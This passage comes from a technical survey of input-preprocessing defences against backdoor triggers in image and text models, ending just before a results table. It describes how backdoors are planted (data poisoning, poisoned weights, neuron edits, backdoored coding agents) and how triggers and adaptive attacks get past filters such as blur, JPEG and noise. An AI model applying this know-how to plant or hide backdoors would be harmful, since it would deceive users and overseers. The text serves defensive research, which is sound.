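# Input preprocessing against backdoor triggers in image and text models

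## Backdoor triggers and the filter placed in front of a model

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that makes the model produce an output chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be a sticker on an object, a faint distortion of a whole picture, a rare word or a type of sentence. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Input preprocessing is a group of defences that leave the model unchanged. They place an input filter in front of it, which alters each input or rejects some inputs to keep working triggers from reaching the model.

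### How a backdoor gets into a model

An image classifier learns from labelled examples, so the simplest way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with the examples. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) did this with road signs in *BadNets*, and researchers still test new filters against the kind of patch they used. Their model found signs in photographs taken from a car and classified them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. They added altered copies of the training photographs to the training set, in which a stop sign had a yellow square on it, about the size of a Post-it note, and the label "speed limit". They then trained the network as usual, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers fitted the labels. The network therefore learned the square along with the signs. In their traffic-sign models, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active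 only when the trigger was in the picture.

The backdoored model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary photographs its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the backdoor. A customer who tests the delivered model on their own photographs sees only the 89.3%, because none of those photographs contains the yellow square. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 82.9%, but the customer would need such a model for comparison to notice the drop. The researchers also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the backdoored model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

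In text, a single word can trigger a backdoor. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, studied a supplier who publishes poisoned weights for a general-purpose language model. The victim downloads them and fine-tunes the model (trains it further, on clean data) to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The model gave one test review, which calls a film lifeless, a 0.10% chance of being positive. Adding the meaningless word "cf" raised this to 100%. In the two stronger versions of the attack, the trigger moved at least 99.8% of negative reviews to "positive", while accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed between 92.2% and 93.1%, compared with 92.9% for a model without the backdoor. The trigger has to be rare, since a common word would set off the backdoor by accident and fine-tuning would probably overwrite its effect. A language model also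 receives each word, or piece of a word, as an integer from a fixed vocabulary, so filtering a word is very different from filtering a patch of pixels.

These attackers need different kinds of access. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, distinguish three cases, in which the user takes someone else's dataset, hands training to someone else's platform, or takes someone else's finished model. The attacker has more control, and the user less, in each successive case. An attack through a dataset doesn't require a break-in. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that developers gather training data from anonymous sources on the web, so an attacker can put corrupted data online and wait for crawlers to collect it.

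An attacker may need very little poisoned data to plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in all of them. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training text. A hundred documents were not enough. The backdoor simply made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and more elaborate behaviour could well require more documents.

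*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a supplier could use poisoned datasets or poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) to compromise coding agents, which can run commands on a user's machine. A supplier can also plant a backdoor without any training. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) covers Lazarus, a technique that does this by rewriting fewer than ten rarely activated neurons in a finished model. Microsoft had not seen attackers use it.

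Triggers resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model err. An attacker making an adversarial example has to search a finished model for a weakness, which is why Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". A backdoor attacker does not need to search, because they choose the trigger before training begins or, with an edit like Lazarus, before the weights reach the user.

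### What the filter has to do

Li and colleagues compare a backdoor attack to opening a door with a key. The backdoor in the model is the lock, the trigger in the input is the key, and the attack works only if the key fits. Pruning and retraining target the backdoor itself. An input filter only alters or removes the trigger, so the backdoor is still in the model if the filter fails.

Without a filter, the suspect model F returns F(x) for an input x. With a filter T in front, it returns F(T(x)). Let x′ be the same input with the trigger added, y the true class and z the class the attacker wants. Without the filter, F(x) = y and F(x′) = z. The filter must prevent F(T(x′)) = z and keep F(T(x)) = y. *ODPure* (2026), a defence for models that locate objects in images, calls these aims *security* and *fidelity*. Ideally, F(T(x′)) = y as well, so that the stop sign with the sticker is classified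 as a stop sign.

The aims conflict because the filter usually can't tell which part of the input is the trigger, so whatever it does to the yellow square, it also does to the letters on the sign. In *REFINE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe "two conflicting goals" and showed the conflict with two filters of adjustable strength. ShrinkPad shrinks the picture and pads the border, while BDMAE hides parts of the picture and has a trained model redraw them. They tested both against a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. As they increased the strength, the attack succeeded less often, but accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell.

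Filtering can severely reduce accuracy on clean images. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested ShrinkPad on traffic signs in 43 classes. The filter cut the success of a BadNets patch from 100% to 3.30%, but it also cut accuracy on signs without a trigger from 98.31% to 41.84%. By a rough calculation from these figures, about three in five signs would have to carry the trigger before the filter prevented more errors than it caused. This comparison slightly understates the filter's benefit, because errors chosen by an attacker are worse than random ones, but the filtered model would still be too inaccurate to use in a car.

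### Counting successes and failures

Nearly every test of a filter measures the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. For example, if 970 of 1,000 triggered inputs get the attacker's label without the filter and 60 get it with the filter, the ASR drops from 97% to 6%.

Benign accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, measured with the filter in place if there is one. If the model gets 950 of 1,000 such inputs right without the filter and 910 with it, the filter lowers benign accuracy from 95% to 91%. This drop affects every user, even if no one attacks the model.

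At an ASR of 6%, 940 of 1,000 triggered inputs escape the attacker's label, but the model may still misclassify them. Yu and colleagues therefore also report poison accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that return to their true class. In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) likewise count a purified input as a success only if the model assigns it the true class. In the traffic-sign test, again with a BadNets patch, a filter named DataElixir had an ASR of 2.49% and a benign accuracy of 94.38%, but the model classified only 41.73% of the triggered signs correctly. It mistook most of the rest for some other sign that wasn't the attacker's choice either.

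The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on which inputs are counted. If the attacker's target class is "speed limit", a speed-limit sign with a yellow square on it that is classified as a speed limit is no evidence that the attack worked. Kurita and colleagues leave out inputs that already belong to the target class. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole test set, so with ten equally common classes, even a perfect model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10%. Ordinary mistakes raise the ASR slightly further. Kurita and colleagues' model with no backdoor classified 4.2% of the negative reviews containing trigger words as positive. An ASR of a few per cent after filtering therefore need not mean that the trigger survived, and comparing two filters at 1% and 3% is mostly pointless without knowing the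 ASR of a model with no backdoor.

### Purifying an input or rejecting it

Purification alters an input and passes it on, so the model still gives an answer, while detection flags an input as suspicious and rejects it. A purifying filter might blur or paint over the yellow square and send the photograph to the classifier. A detecting filter would reject the photograph, leaving the car or its driver without a classification. *BDFirewall* (2025) criticizes detection mainly because it merely discards samples. This matters little if a human reviewer can check each rejected input in a few minutes, as might happen with suspicious film reviews, but it matters for a moving car, which needs an answer.

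A detector makes a yes-or-no decision, so it needs other measures. Li and colleagues list precision, the share of flagged inputs that really carry a trigger, and recall, the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags. Precision depends heavily on how common triggers are. If a detector wrongly flags 3% of ordinary inputs, the error is tolerable in a test set where half the inputs carry triggers, but it produces about 300 false alarms for each triggered input in a stream where only one input in 10,000 carries one.

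Many filters both detect triggers and remove them. *Lite-BD* (2026) transforms an image in up to two stages and checks whether the model's label changes. If the label stays the same through both stages, the image is treated as trigger-free. DataElixir first decides whether an image looks poisoned and rebuilds only those that do. This leaves ordinary images unchanged, but any trigger the first step misses reaches the model intact. Yu and colleagues suspect this is why DataElixir has both high benign accuracy and a high attack success rate in some tests. When the trigger was a slight warp of the whole traffic sign instead of a patch, benign accuracy was 95.02% and the attack success rate was 56.13%.

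### What the defender has to work with

A defender usually has little more than a model from someone else and a suspicion that it has a backdoor. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy sort defenders by access. A white-box defender can inspect the weights and perhaps the training data, a grey-box defender has part of this access, and a black-box defender can only send inputs and read the outputs. Recent image filters are mostly designed for a black-box defender who also doesn't know what the trigger looks like, which inputs carry it, or whether the model has a backdoor at all. A purifying filter therefore often has to treat every input, which reduces benign accuracy.

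Papers differ in what else they assume the defender has. In Chen and colleagues' work, the defender has a set of unlabelled clean images from the same source as the training data. Yu and colleagues rule that out and exclude methods that need such images from their comparison. But they assume a separate image-tagging model that nobody has tampered with, so a defender who distrusts one downloaded model has to trust another. Because these assumptions differ so much, the results shouldn't be ranked together.

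The attacker, for their part, may have had complete control over training. What they don't control, as Li and colleagues note, is the path an input takes once the user has the model, and the user is free to put a filter there. (An attacker who expects a particular filter can prepare an adaptive trigger, one designed to survive it.)

That freedom is most of the appeal when the user can't retrain the model. A customer who reaches the model through a supplier's interface can't change its weights. A customer who has the weights may lack clean data or computing power, and retraining may not work anyway. According to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on a study from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic, a backdoor created by poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training text survived several rounds of further training on clean data. The largest model, with four billion parameters,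 produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the triggered prompts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower, possibly much lower. Souly and colleagues, however, found that continued clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Retraining sometimes helps, but the user has no good way of knowing when it has.

A Microsoft researcher quoted by Help Net Security says that reliably detecting edits like Lazarus in a model's weights requires the original, unmodified weights for comparison. If the supplier planted the backdoor from the start, no clean original exists. A filter needs neither the original weights nor the model's history, because it acts on the input. Something in the input triggers the backdoor whether it came from poisoned web pages, a dishonest training service or a few rewritten neurons. However, the filter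 delays every query and, as Abbasi and colleagues add, produces false positives.

A filter can remove the yellow square or the stray "cf" without taking anything useful from the sign or the review. But in the study that 凤凰网 reports, the trigger was a string in a file path, and in one Lazarus demonstration it was a change of date. An agent may need the path and the date to do its job, so a filter that removes them fails at fidelity, regardless of the ASR.

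## How pixels and words become numbers, and where gradients stop

A neural network does arithmetic, so the yellow square on the stop sign and the "cf" in the film review must both become numbers before a model can process them. Images and text are converted to numbers in very different ways, which causes most of the differences between image filters and text filters.

### An image is already an array

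A digital photograph stores three brightness values for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Software usually divides them by 255, so every value lies between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so it has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Raising one of them from 120/255 to 121/255 gives another valid picture, and nobody could tell the two apart. Even a change to all 3,072 numbers can be invisible. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested defences against adversarial examples in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they allowed every value to change by up to 8/256, and they regard images with such small distortions as visually identical to the originals.

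Small changes to the input are valid, and the gradient measures how the model's output responds to them. For each number in the input, it gives the rate at which the output would rise if that number rose slightly. Together, these rates point in the direction in which a small change has the largest effect. A gradient exists only where the computation is differentiable, which roughly means that the output changes smoothly with the input, without jumps. An image classifier is a long chain of such smooth steps, so software can trace the gradient from the label back to the pixels. An attacker follows the gradient in small steps to make an adversarial example, and a defender can use it to train a filter.

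### A sentence needs three conversions

A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Transformers* (2025), "thanks for all the" becomes 5, 4000, 10532, 2224. These integers are only labels, so their order has no useful meaning, and a fractional value such as 5.5 does not correspond to any token.

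Each integer then becomes a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. For BERT, a language model common in backdoor research, that length is 30,522. The model multiplies the vector by a matrix with one row per token. The zeros cancel every row except the token's own, which is its embedding, a list of real numbers that the model learned in training. Most software gets the same result by looking up the row directly. According to the online tutorial *Embeddings*, the matrix in the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B has 248,320 rows of 1,024 numbers and makes up roughly a third of the model.

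A vocabulary of four words and embeddings of two numbers are enough to see how this works:

| Token | One-hot vector | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| dull | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (−3, 1) |
| good | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| fine | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| film | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 2) |

For "good", the multiplication is 0 × (−3, 1) + 1 × (2, 1) + 0 × (1, 1) + 0 × (0, 2) = (2, 1).

### A gradient step lands between words

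Suppose that the model's score for "positive review" is simply the first number of the embedding, so "dull" scores −3. An attacker wants to raise the score by following the gradient, as they would with a picture. For a vector (a, b, c, d) in place of the one-hot vector, the score is −3a + 2b + c, so the gradient is (−3, 2, 1, 0). A step of one tenth of the gradient, starting from "dull", gives

(1, 0, 0, 0) + 0.1 × (−3, 2, 1, 0) = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0).

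The score has risen to −1.6, the value predicted from the gradient. But the new vector is 70% "dull", 20% "good" and 10% "fine", which nobody can type. Its embedding is (−1.6, 1), which isn't in the table. The nearest embedding is that of "dull", at a distance of 1.4, so rounding to the nearest word undoes the step.

Real models have the same problem on a larger scale. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that a plain gradient search often ends at a vector with small weights on many tokens. This vector may produce exactly the output the search was optimizing for, although it matches no token. Shen and colleagues explain that training covers only the embeddings of valid tokens, so the model's behaviour between them is largely undefined.

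The smallest edit to a one-hot vector is a full replacement. Changing "good" to "fine" turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the change has length √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41. The smallest change to a pixel is 1/255, or about 0.004. Changing "good" to "dull" also gives a length of √2, because one-hot vectors put all words equally far apart. Embeddings have degrees of similarity (in the table, "good" is at distance 1 from "fine" and 5 from "dull"), but a text can only use the points that correspond to tokens.

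A 20-token text with a 50,000-token vocabulary has 20 × 49,999 = 999,980 possible single-token replacements. A CIFAR-10 picture has a similar number of single-value changes, 3,072 × 255 = 783,360. The picture's values are ordered, and one gradient calculation estimates the effect of all the small changes at once. For the text, the gradient can help identify promising replacements, but each one is a large change, so the estimate may be badly wrong. The search then has to test candidates one by one, and there are about 475 billion ways to replace two tokens.

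Discreteness makes such searches harder but not hopeless. *TIGER* (2026) notes that an attacker reconstructing private training data can optimise an image directly but has to map optimised text embeddings back to valid tokens. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested how well this mapping can work by trying to recover ten-token texts from the numbers that GPT-2, a small language model, computes in its last layer. Their method moves an embedding freely until the model's numbers match, then looks for a nearby token that fits. It recovered 66.9% of the texts exactly, and 97.5% with twice as many search steps and up to 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000. In some failures, the search had converged but the method still chose the wrong token. Most of the errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together.

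### One-hot encoding is not a defence

One-hot encoding doesn't protect a text model from backdoor triggers, because it removes nothing from the input. The token "cf" has its own position in the vocabulary, so its one-hot vector has a 1 there, and the model receives the complete embedding of "cf". Kurita and colleagues' poisoned models also converted tokens to embeddings, and the trigger still worked.

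The gradient stops at the choice of token, because a text contains either "dull" or "good" and nothing in between. It still reaches the one-hot vector, because the embedding multiplication is differentiable. In the example with four words, that gradient was (−3, 2, 1, 0). When Shen and colleagues write that the embedding layer cuts the gradient, they mean the lookup by integer row number, which has no useful derivative. Writing the lookup as a multiplication restores the gradient. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes a scanner that rewrites models in this way to search for triggers with softened one-hot vectors. On ordinary text, the rewritten model behaves exactly like the original.

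"Discrete" and "non-differentiable" are therefore different properties. Stored pixels are discrete, with 256 possible values each, but this hardly matters because the network can calculate with a value like 120.4/255, and rounding it to 120/255 afterwards changes almost nothing. JPEG compression blocks gradients even though images aren't discrete in the way sentences are, because it rounds numbers calculated from blocks of pixels. Both 2.30 and 2.31 round to 2, and the result jumps to 3 only when the value passes 2.5. The gradient of rounding is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist at the jumps.

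Some newer models represent images and text as tokens in one shared space. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) studies backdoors in these models. An input filter can still work on the pixels before the model turns them into tokens.

### What a filter can do to words

*BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) compares image and text inputs from the attacker's side. An attacker can add a faint pattern to the numbers in a picture, but adding 0.5 to the word "movie" is meaningless. A patch in the corner of a photograph usually covers nothing important, but text rarely has a part that is clearly unimportant. One extra letter turns "not" into "knot" and may reverse the meaning of a sentence. The trigger's position also matters more in text, because language models are good at recognising word order, while the usual image networks respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears.

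A defender faces the same obstacles. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, but the average of "dull" and "film" in the table is (−1.5, 1.5), which doesn't correspond to any word. Adding a little noise to a one-hot vector doesn't produce a word either. A defender could add noise to the embeddings, but those are inside the model, where a customer who only has an interface can't change them, so an input filter for text has to return text.

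The nearest substitutes for blur and noise are therefore edits to the wording or spelling. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) suggests countering its own attacks by adding noise to the least significant digits of a numerical input, or by using a second language model to correct typos in a prompt. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) tries synonyms, translation ("white cat" becomes "white gato") and single-character changes ("beautiful car" becomes "beautful car"). A person still understands "beautful", but a tokeniser will probably split it differently from "beautiful", so the model receives different integers.

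These edits are meant to preserve meaning, but they sometimes change it. Changing every pixel in a photo of a stop sign by 1/255 will almost certainly leave the sign recognizable. Replacing one word in a short review is more likely to change what the review says, and even a single-character edit can do so by turning "not" into "knot".

The visible size of an edit is also a poor guide to how much it changes the tokens. Chen, Salem and colleagues tested triggers made of invisible characters. Many of these make the tokeniser treat the surrounding word as unknown, so the model gets a different token. The attack success rate was between 99.3% and 100% on three review datasets.

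Because text is discrete, a defender can remove the trigger "cf" completely by deleting it, while a blurred yellow square is still a yellowish blotch that the backdoor may recognise. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that a text defence can examine individual words in a way that has no counterpart for images. Reese and colleagues report that detection techniques developed for images often fail on language, and that their teams needed significant extra work to adapt them.

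Training a purifying filter is also harder for text. If an image filter is differentiable and the defender has the model's weights, the defender can measure the model's error on filtered pictures and send the gradient back through the model into the filter. A text filter has to choose words, usually by picking the one with the highest score. If "good" scores 0.40 and "fine" scores 0.30, raising "fine" to 0.31 still gives "good", so the gradient through the choice is zero and can't be used to train the filter.

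*Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem from the attacker's side. The attackers train a language model to write a different trigger sentence for each input, using the classifier's errors as feedback. To let gradients through, they replace the discrete choice of each word with a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax. The attack success rate was about 94% on three datasets with this training, compared with 87% to 90% when the sentence writer was untrained. A defender with the model's weights could presumably train a purifier using the same approximation. A black-box defender gets no gradient from the model for images or text, so they have to train a purifier separately or use an existing one.

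### Thermometer encoding and its defeat

The idea of using an encoding as a defence comes from research on adversarial examples in images. *Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples* (Buckman et al., 2018) replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the six thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. A plain one-hot code would put all brightness levels equally far apart, like the words in a vocabulary. The thermometer code keeps their order: 0.66 and 0.71 differ in one place, while 0.66 and 0.16 differ in five.

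The encoding was meant to keep the network from responding nearly linearly to pixels, which some researchers thought was the cause of adversarial examples. It also stopped the gradient, since nearby values such as 0.660 and 0.664 have the same code. Buckman and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, in which the model also learns from adversarial examples. They reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack then known rose from 50.00% to 79.16%.

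Athalye and colleagues showed that the improvement came from the failure of the attack. They write a model with a preprocessor as f(g(x)), which also describes a suspect model behind an input filter. Their own attack runs the real preprocessor g to calculate the output, but finds the gradient using a smooth approximation of g, here a gradual ramp in place of each jump from 0 to 1. The resulting gradient points in a useful direction but is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps.

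Against a thermometer-encoded model without adversarial training, Buckman and colleagues' attack had reduced accuracy to 50%. The new attack reduced it to 0% without changing any pixel value by more than 8/256. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training without the encoding. The original results had already contained a warning sign, because adversarial examples made on a different model had reduced accuracy to 67%, more than the attack with full access to the defended model had, although full access should make an attack stronger.

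JPEG compression was even easier to get around. A compressed picture looks much like the original, so Athalye and colleagues left the compression out of the backward pass, where gradients are computed. JPEG was one of five image transformations that another group had proposed as defences, and the attack reduced accuracy to 0% even with the strongest of the five. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences in total, all from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

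The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a preprocessor that combines thermometer encoding with one-hot encoding of pixels, which its designers tested against only two attacks. The belief that one-hot encoding is a defence may come from work like this. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) groups thermometer encoding with image compression because both break the smooth connection between input and output. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, and many researchers began to treat a defence without them as sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that the list misses some cases.

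### A planted trigger needs no gradient

Blocked gradients somewhat hinder the search for an adversarial example, but a backdoor attacker already has the trigger. In Chen, Salem and colleagues' main setting, the attacker supplies poisoned training data and needs no knowledge of the model's architecture or weights. When they poisoned 3% of a set of film reviews, triggers made by changing the spelling of a word had an attack success rate of 98.9%.

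A filter that blocks every gradient but returns its input unchanged would have no effect on the attack success rate (ASR). Thermometer encoding comes close to this. If a user trained a thermometer-encoded model on Gu and colleagues' poisoned road signs, the yellow square would become a fixed pattern of zeros and ones, which the network could presumably learn as easily as the yellow pixels.

JPEG may change a faint trigger pattern so much that it no longer activates the backdoor, which Li and colleagues compare to a key no longer fitting its lock. This is unrelated to JPEG's effect on the gradient. In *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026), a robot-control model's backdoor, triggered by an object, still succeeded at least 87% of the time after heavy compression or added noise.

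A missing gradient can be a bigger problem for the defender than for the attacker, because the defender may want to follow gradients through the model to identify the trigger. Gradients are also useful to an attacker designing an adaptive trigger for a known filter, who can also use Athalye and colleagues' smooth approximations.

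## Fixed image transformations: resizing, blurring, compression and noise

The simplest image filters treat every picture alike and need no training. The user shrinks, blurs or compresses the picture, or adds noise, and sends the result to the suspect model. This takes very little computing time and doesn't require the model's weights, clean data or any idea of what the trigger looks like. The filter works only if it damages the trigger more than the object in the picture. Each operation damages different features of the picture, so each one misses some triggers.

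### Moving a patch

A backdoored network can learn a patch together with its position. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 black-and-grey square in the bottom right corner of a quarter of the training pictures. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% with the square in that corner, but fell below 50% when they moved it two or three pixels. Position usually matters little to image networks, but these networks apparently learned it because the square was always in the same corner during training.

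Li, Zhai and colleagues used this weakness to design two filters, which later papers still use for comparison. Flip mirrors the picture, so the square moves to the bottom left. ShrinkPad shrinks the picture by a few pixels and places it at random on a black background of the original size. With a shrinkage of four pixels, a CIFAR-10 picture is 28 pixels wide and can sit in 5 × 5 = 25 positions. The square shrinks to about 2.6 pixels wide, and only one of the 25 positions leaves it in the bottom right corner.

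They tested the filters on a black-and-white square, a faint version of it, and a trigger that is symmetric from left to right. For one of the networks, ResNet-34, the ASRs were:

| Trigger | No filter | Flip | ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 100% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| Faint square | 100% | 0.8% | 18.2% | 1.8% |
| Symmetric trigger | 98.7% | 98.8% | 24.2% | 4.8% |

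Benign accuracy for the model with the plain square fell from 94.1% to 93.6% with Flip and to 91.4% with the four-pixel ShrinkPad. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), the shorter version of the study, explains that Flip's one failure occurs because mirroring leaves a symmetric trigger unchanged. The two-pixel ShrinkPad is weaker because it can place the shrunken image in only nine positions and never moves the square by more than two pixels in either direction. On the other network, VGG-19, it left the symmetric trigger with an ASR of 67.1%.

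Flipping is also unsuitable for some pictures. In *DeepSweep* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), flipping traffic signs reduced benign accuracy from 96.0% to 53.5%, probably because a mirrored "turn left" sign is a "turn right" sign. Neither flipping nor ShrinkPad does much against a trigger that covers the whole picture. In the same study, a watermark across CIFAR-10 pictures had an ASR of 88% after flipping and 100% after ShrinkPad. An attacker who expects these filters can restore most of the ASR by applying the same flips and shifts to the poisoned training pictures.

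### What a blur removes

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The parameter σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Along a row, a three-pixel blur gives the centre a weight of 1 and each neighbour a weight of w = e^(−1/(2σ²)), then divides all three by 1 + 2w so that they add up to 1. For σ = 1, w is 0.607 and the final weights are 0.274, 0.452 and 0.274. A 3×3 blur applies these weights along the rows and then along the columns.

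Suppose that a trigger makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker, like a chessboard with one-pixel squares. Blurring the triggered picture gives the blurred picture plus the blurred trigger, so the trigger can be worked out separately. Along a row, both neighbours of a light pixel are dark, so the blur leaves

0.452 − 0.274 − 0.274 = −0.096

of the original amplitude. The minus sign means that light and dark have swapped. The pass along the columns multiplies by −0.096 again, which leaves 0.009, or about 1%. For σ = 0.5, the weights are 0.107, 0.787 and 0.107. One pass leaves 0.787 − 2 × 0.107 = 0.57, and two passes leave 33%.

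Now make the squares of the chessboard two pixels wide. Each pixel has one neighbour of its own shade and one of the opposite shade, and these cancel. Only the centre weight remains, so a blur with σ = 1 leaves 0.452² = 0.20, or 20%. Away from the edges of the picture, the same arithmetic gives:

| Trigger pattern | Amplitude left at σ = 0.5 | Amplitude left at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chessboard, one-pixel squares | 33% | 1% |
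| Stripes, one pixel wide | 57% | 10% (light and dark swapped) |
| Chessboard, two-pixel squares | 62% | 20% |
| Inside of a large plain patch | 100% | 100% |

A blur removes detail finer than a certain width, so an attacker can evade it by using a coarser pattern. The trigger's remaining amplitude after a blur doesn't translate directly into an attack success rate (ASR). In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured an ASR of 96% for a one-pixel chessboard after a blur with σ = 0.5, and under 1% with σ = 1.

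Shrinking a picture and enlarging it again has a similar effect. Halving the size replaces each 2×2 block of pixels with its average. Each block of the one-pixel chessboard has two light and two dark pixels, so the pattern vanishes. A two-pixel chessboard survives intact in the small picture if its squares line up with the blocks, but vanishes if they are off by one pixel.

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, so whether it removes a trigger depends on the trigger's area. In a 5×5 neighbourhood, a bright spot must cover at least 13 of the 25 pixels to determine the median. On a darker background away from the image's edge, the filter therefore completely removes a bright 3×3 square, which covers only 9 pixels, but leaves the middle of a much larger bright patch unchanged.

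### Compression and noise

JPEG compression discards detail in a less regular way. The software separates brightness from colour, usually stores the colour at a lower resolution, and cuts the picture into blocks of 8×8 values. It describes each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, from a flat area to a fine chessboard, each with a coefficient for its strength. It then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Fine patterns generally get larger steps because people hardly notice their loss, and a lower quality setting makes all the steps larger.

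For example, suppose a broad pattern has a coefficient of 120 and a step of 10, while a fine trigger pattern has a coefficient of 12 and a step of 50. The broad pattern is stored as 120/10 = 12 and restored as 120. The trigger becomes 12/50 = 0.24, which rounds to 0, so it is removed from that block. At a higher quality setting with a step of 10, the trigger would be stored as 1 and restored as 10, almost intact.

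The effect of compression also depends on the underlying image. If the image already contributes 20 to the fine coefficient, the trigger raises the total to 32. Compression rounds 20/50 to 0 but 32/50 to 1, which is restored as 50, so the difference the trigger makes in that block grows from 12 to 50. On average, though, compression weakens fine and faint patterns most. Li, Chen and Chen (2026) found in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* that many invisible triggers depend on such detail, whereas a sturdier trigger for object detectors in *BadDet+* (2026) still had an ASR above 60% at a JPEG quality of 25.

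Noise adds a random amount to every value and should drown out faint patterns. According to *BDFirewall*, even minimal noise can disrupt nearly invisible triggers. But Li, Zhai and colleagues found that it did nothing against their black-and-white square on ResNet-34:

| Standard deviation of the noise (brightness levels out of 255) | Benign accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% | 100% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 100% |
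| 10 | 79.8% | 100% |
| 15 | 58.1% | 100% |
| 20 | 36.4% | 100% |

At the strongest setting, the model misclassified nearly two thirds of the clean pictures but still recognised the trigger every time. Even the faint square had an ASR of 99.5%. Its light and dark pixels were still 0.2 × 255 = 51 levels apart, far more than the noise. The trigger also appeared in a fifth to a quarter of the training pictures, so the model had learned it thoroughly. Changing the brightness, contrast or saturation was equally ineffective as a defence, although it reduced benign accuracy only slightly.

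A pattern weaker than the noise can also survive if it covers enough pixels. Suppose a trigger changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 2 levels, up or down, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 20. A detector built for this pattern could flip the sign of each value where the trigger is negative, then add up all the values. The trigger would contribute 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 to the sum, and the noise typically about 20 × √3,072 ≈ 1,100. A trained network is unlikely to be so efficient, which is consistent with the fragile triggers in *BDFirewall*, but noise won't necessarily disable a trigger just because it is hard to see.

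### Retraining the model to suit the filter

Qiu and colleagues searched for better transformations by testing 71 ready-made image functions, including shifts, compression, median filters and simulated rain. They tried each against three triggers: a watermark across photographs of celebrities, a small visible pattern on CIFAR-10 pictures and a nearly invisible one. They kept only functions that left benign accuracy above 70% in all three cases. The best of these, a random combination of shifting, rotating and rescaling, lowered the average ASR only from 98.8% to 58.3%, so no function that preserved enough accuracy was effective alone.

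They therefore changed the model as well. First they distorted 10,000 clean pictures with the six best functions and trained the suspect model on them for five more rounds. Then they put a filter in front of the retrained model, made of two median filters and the random shift, rotation and rescaling. They also tried all six functions as the filter, with and without retraining, which gives a direct comparison. Each cell shows benign accuracy, then ASR:

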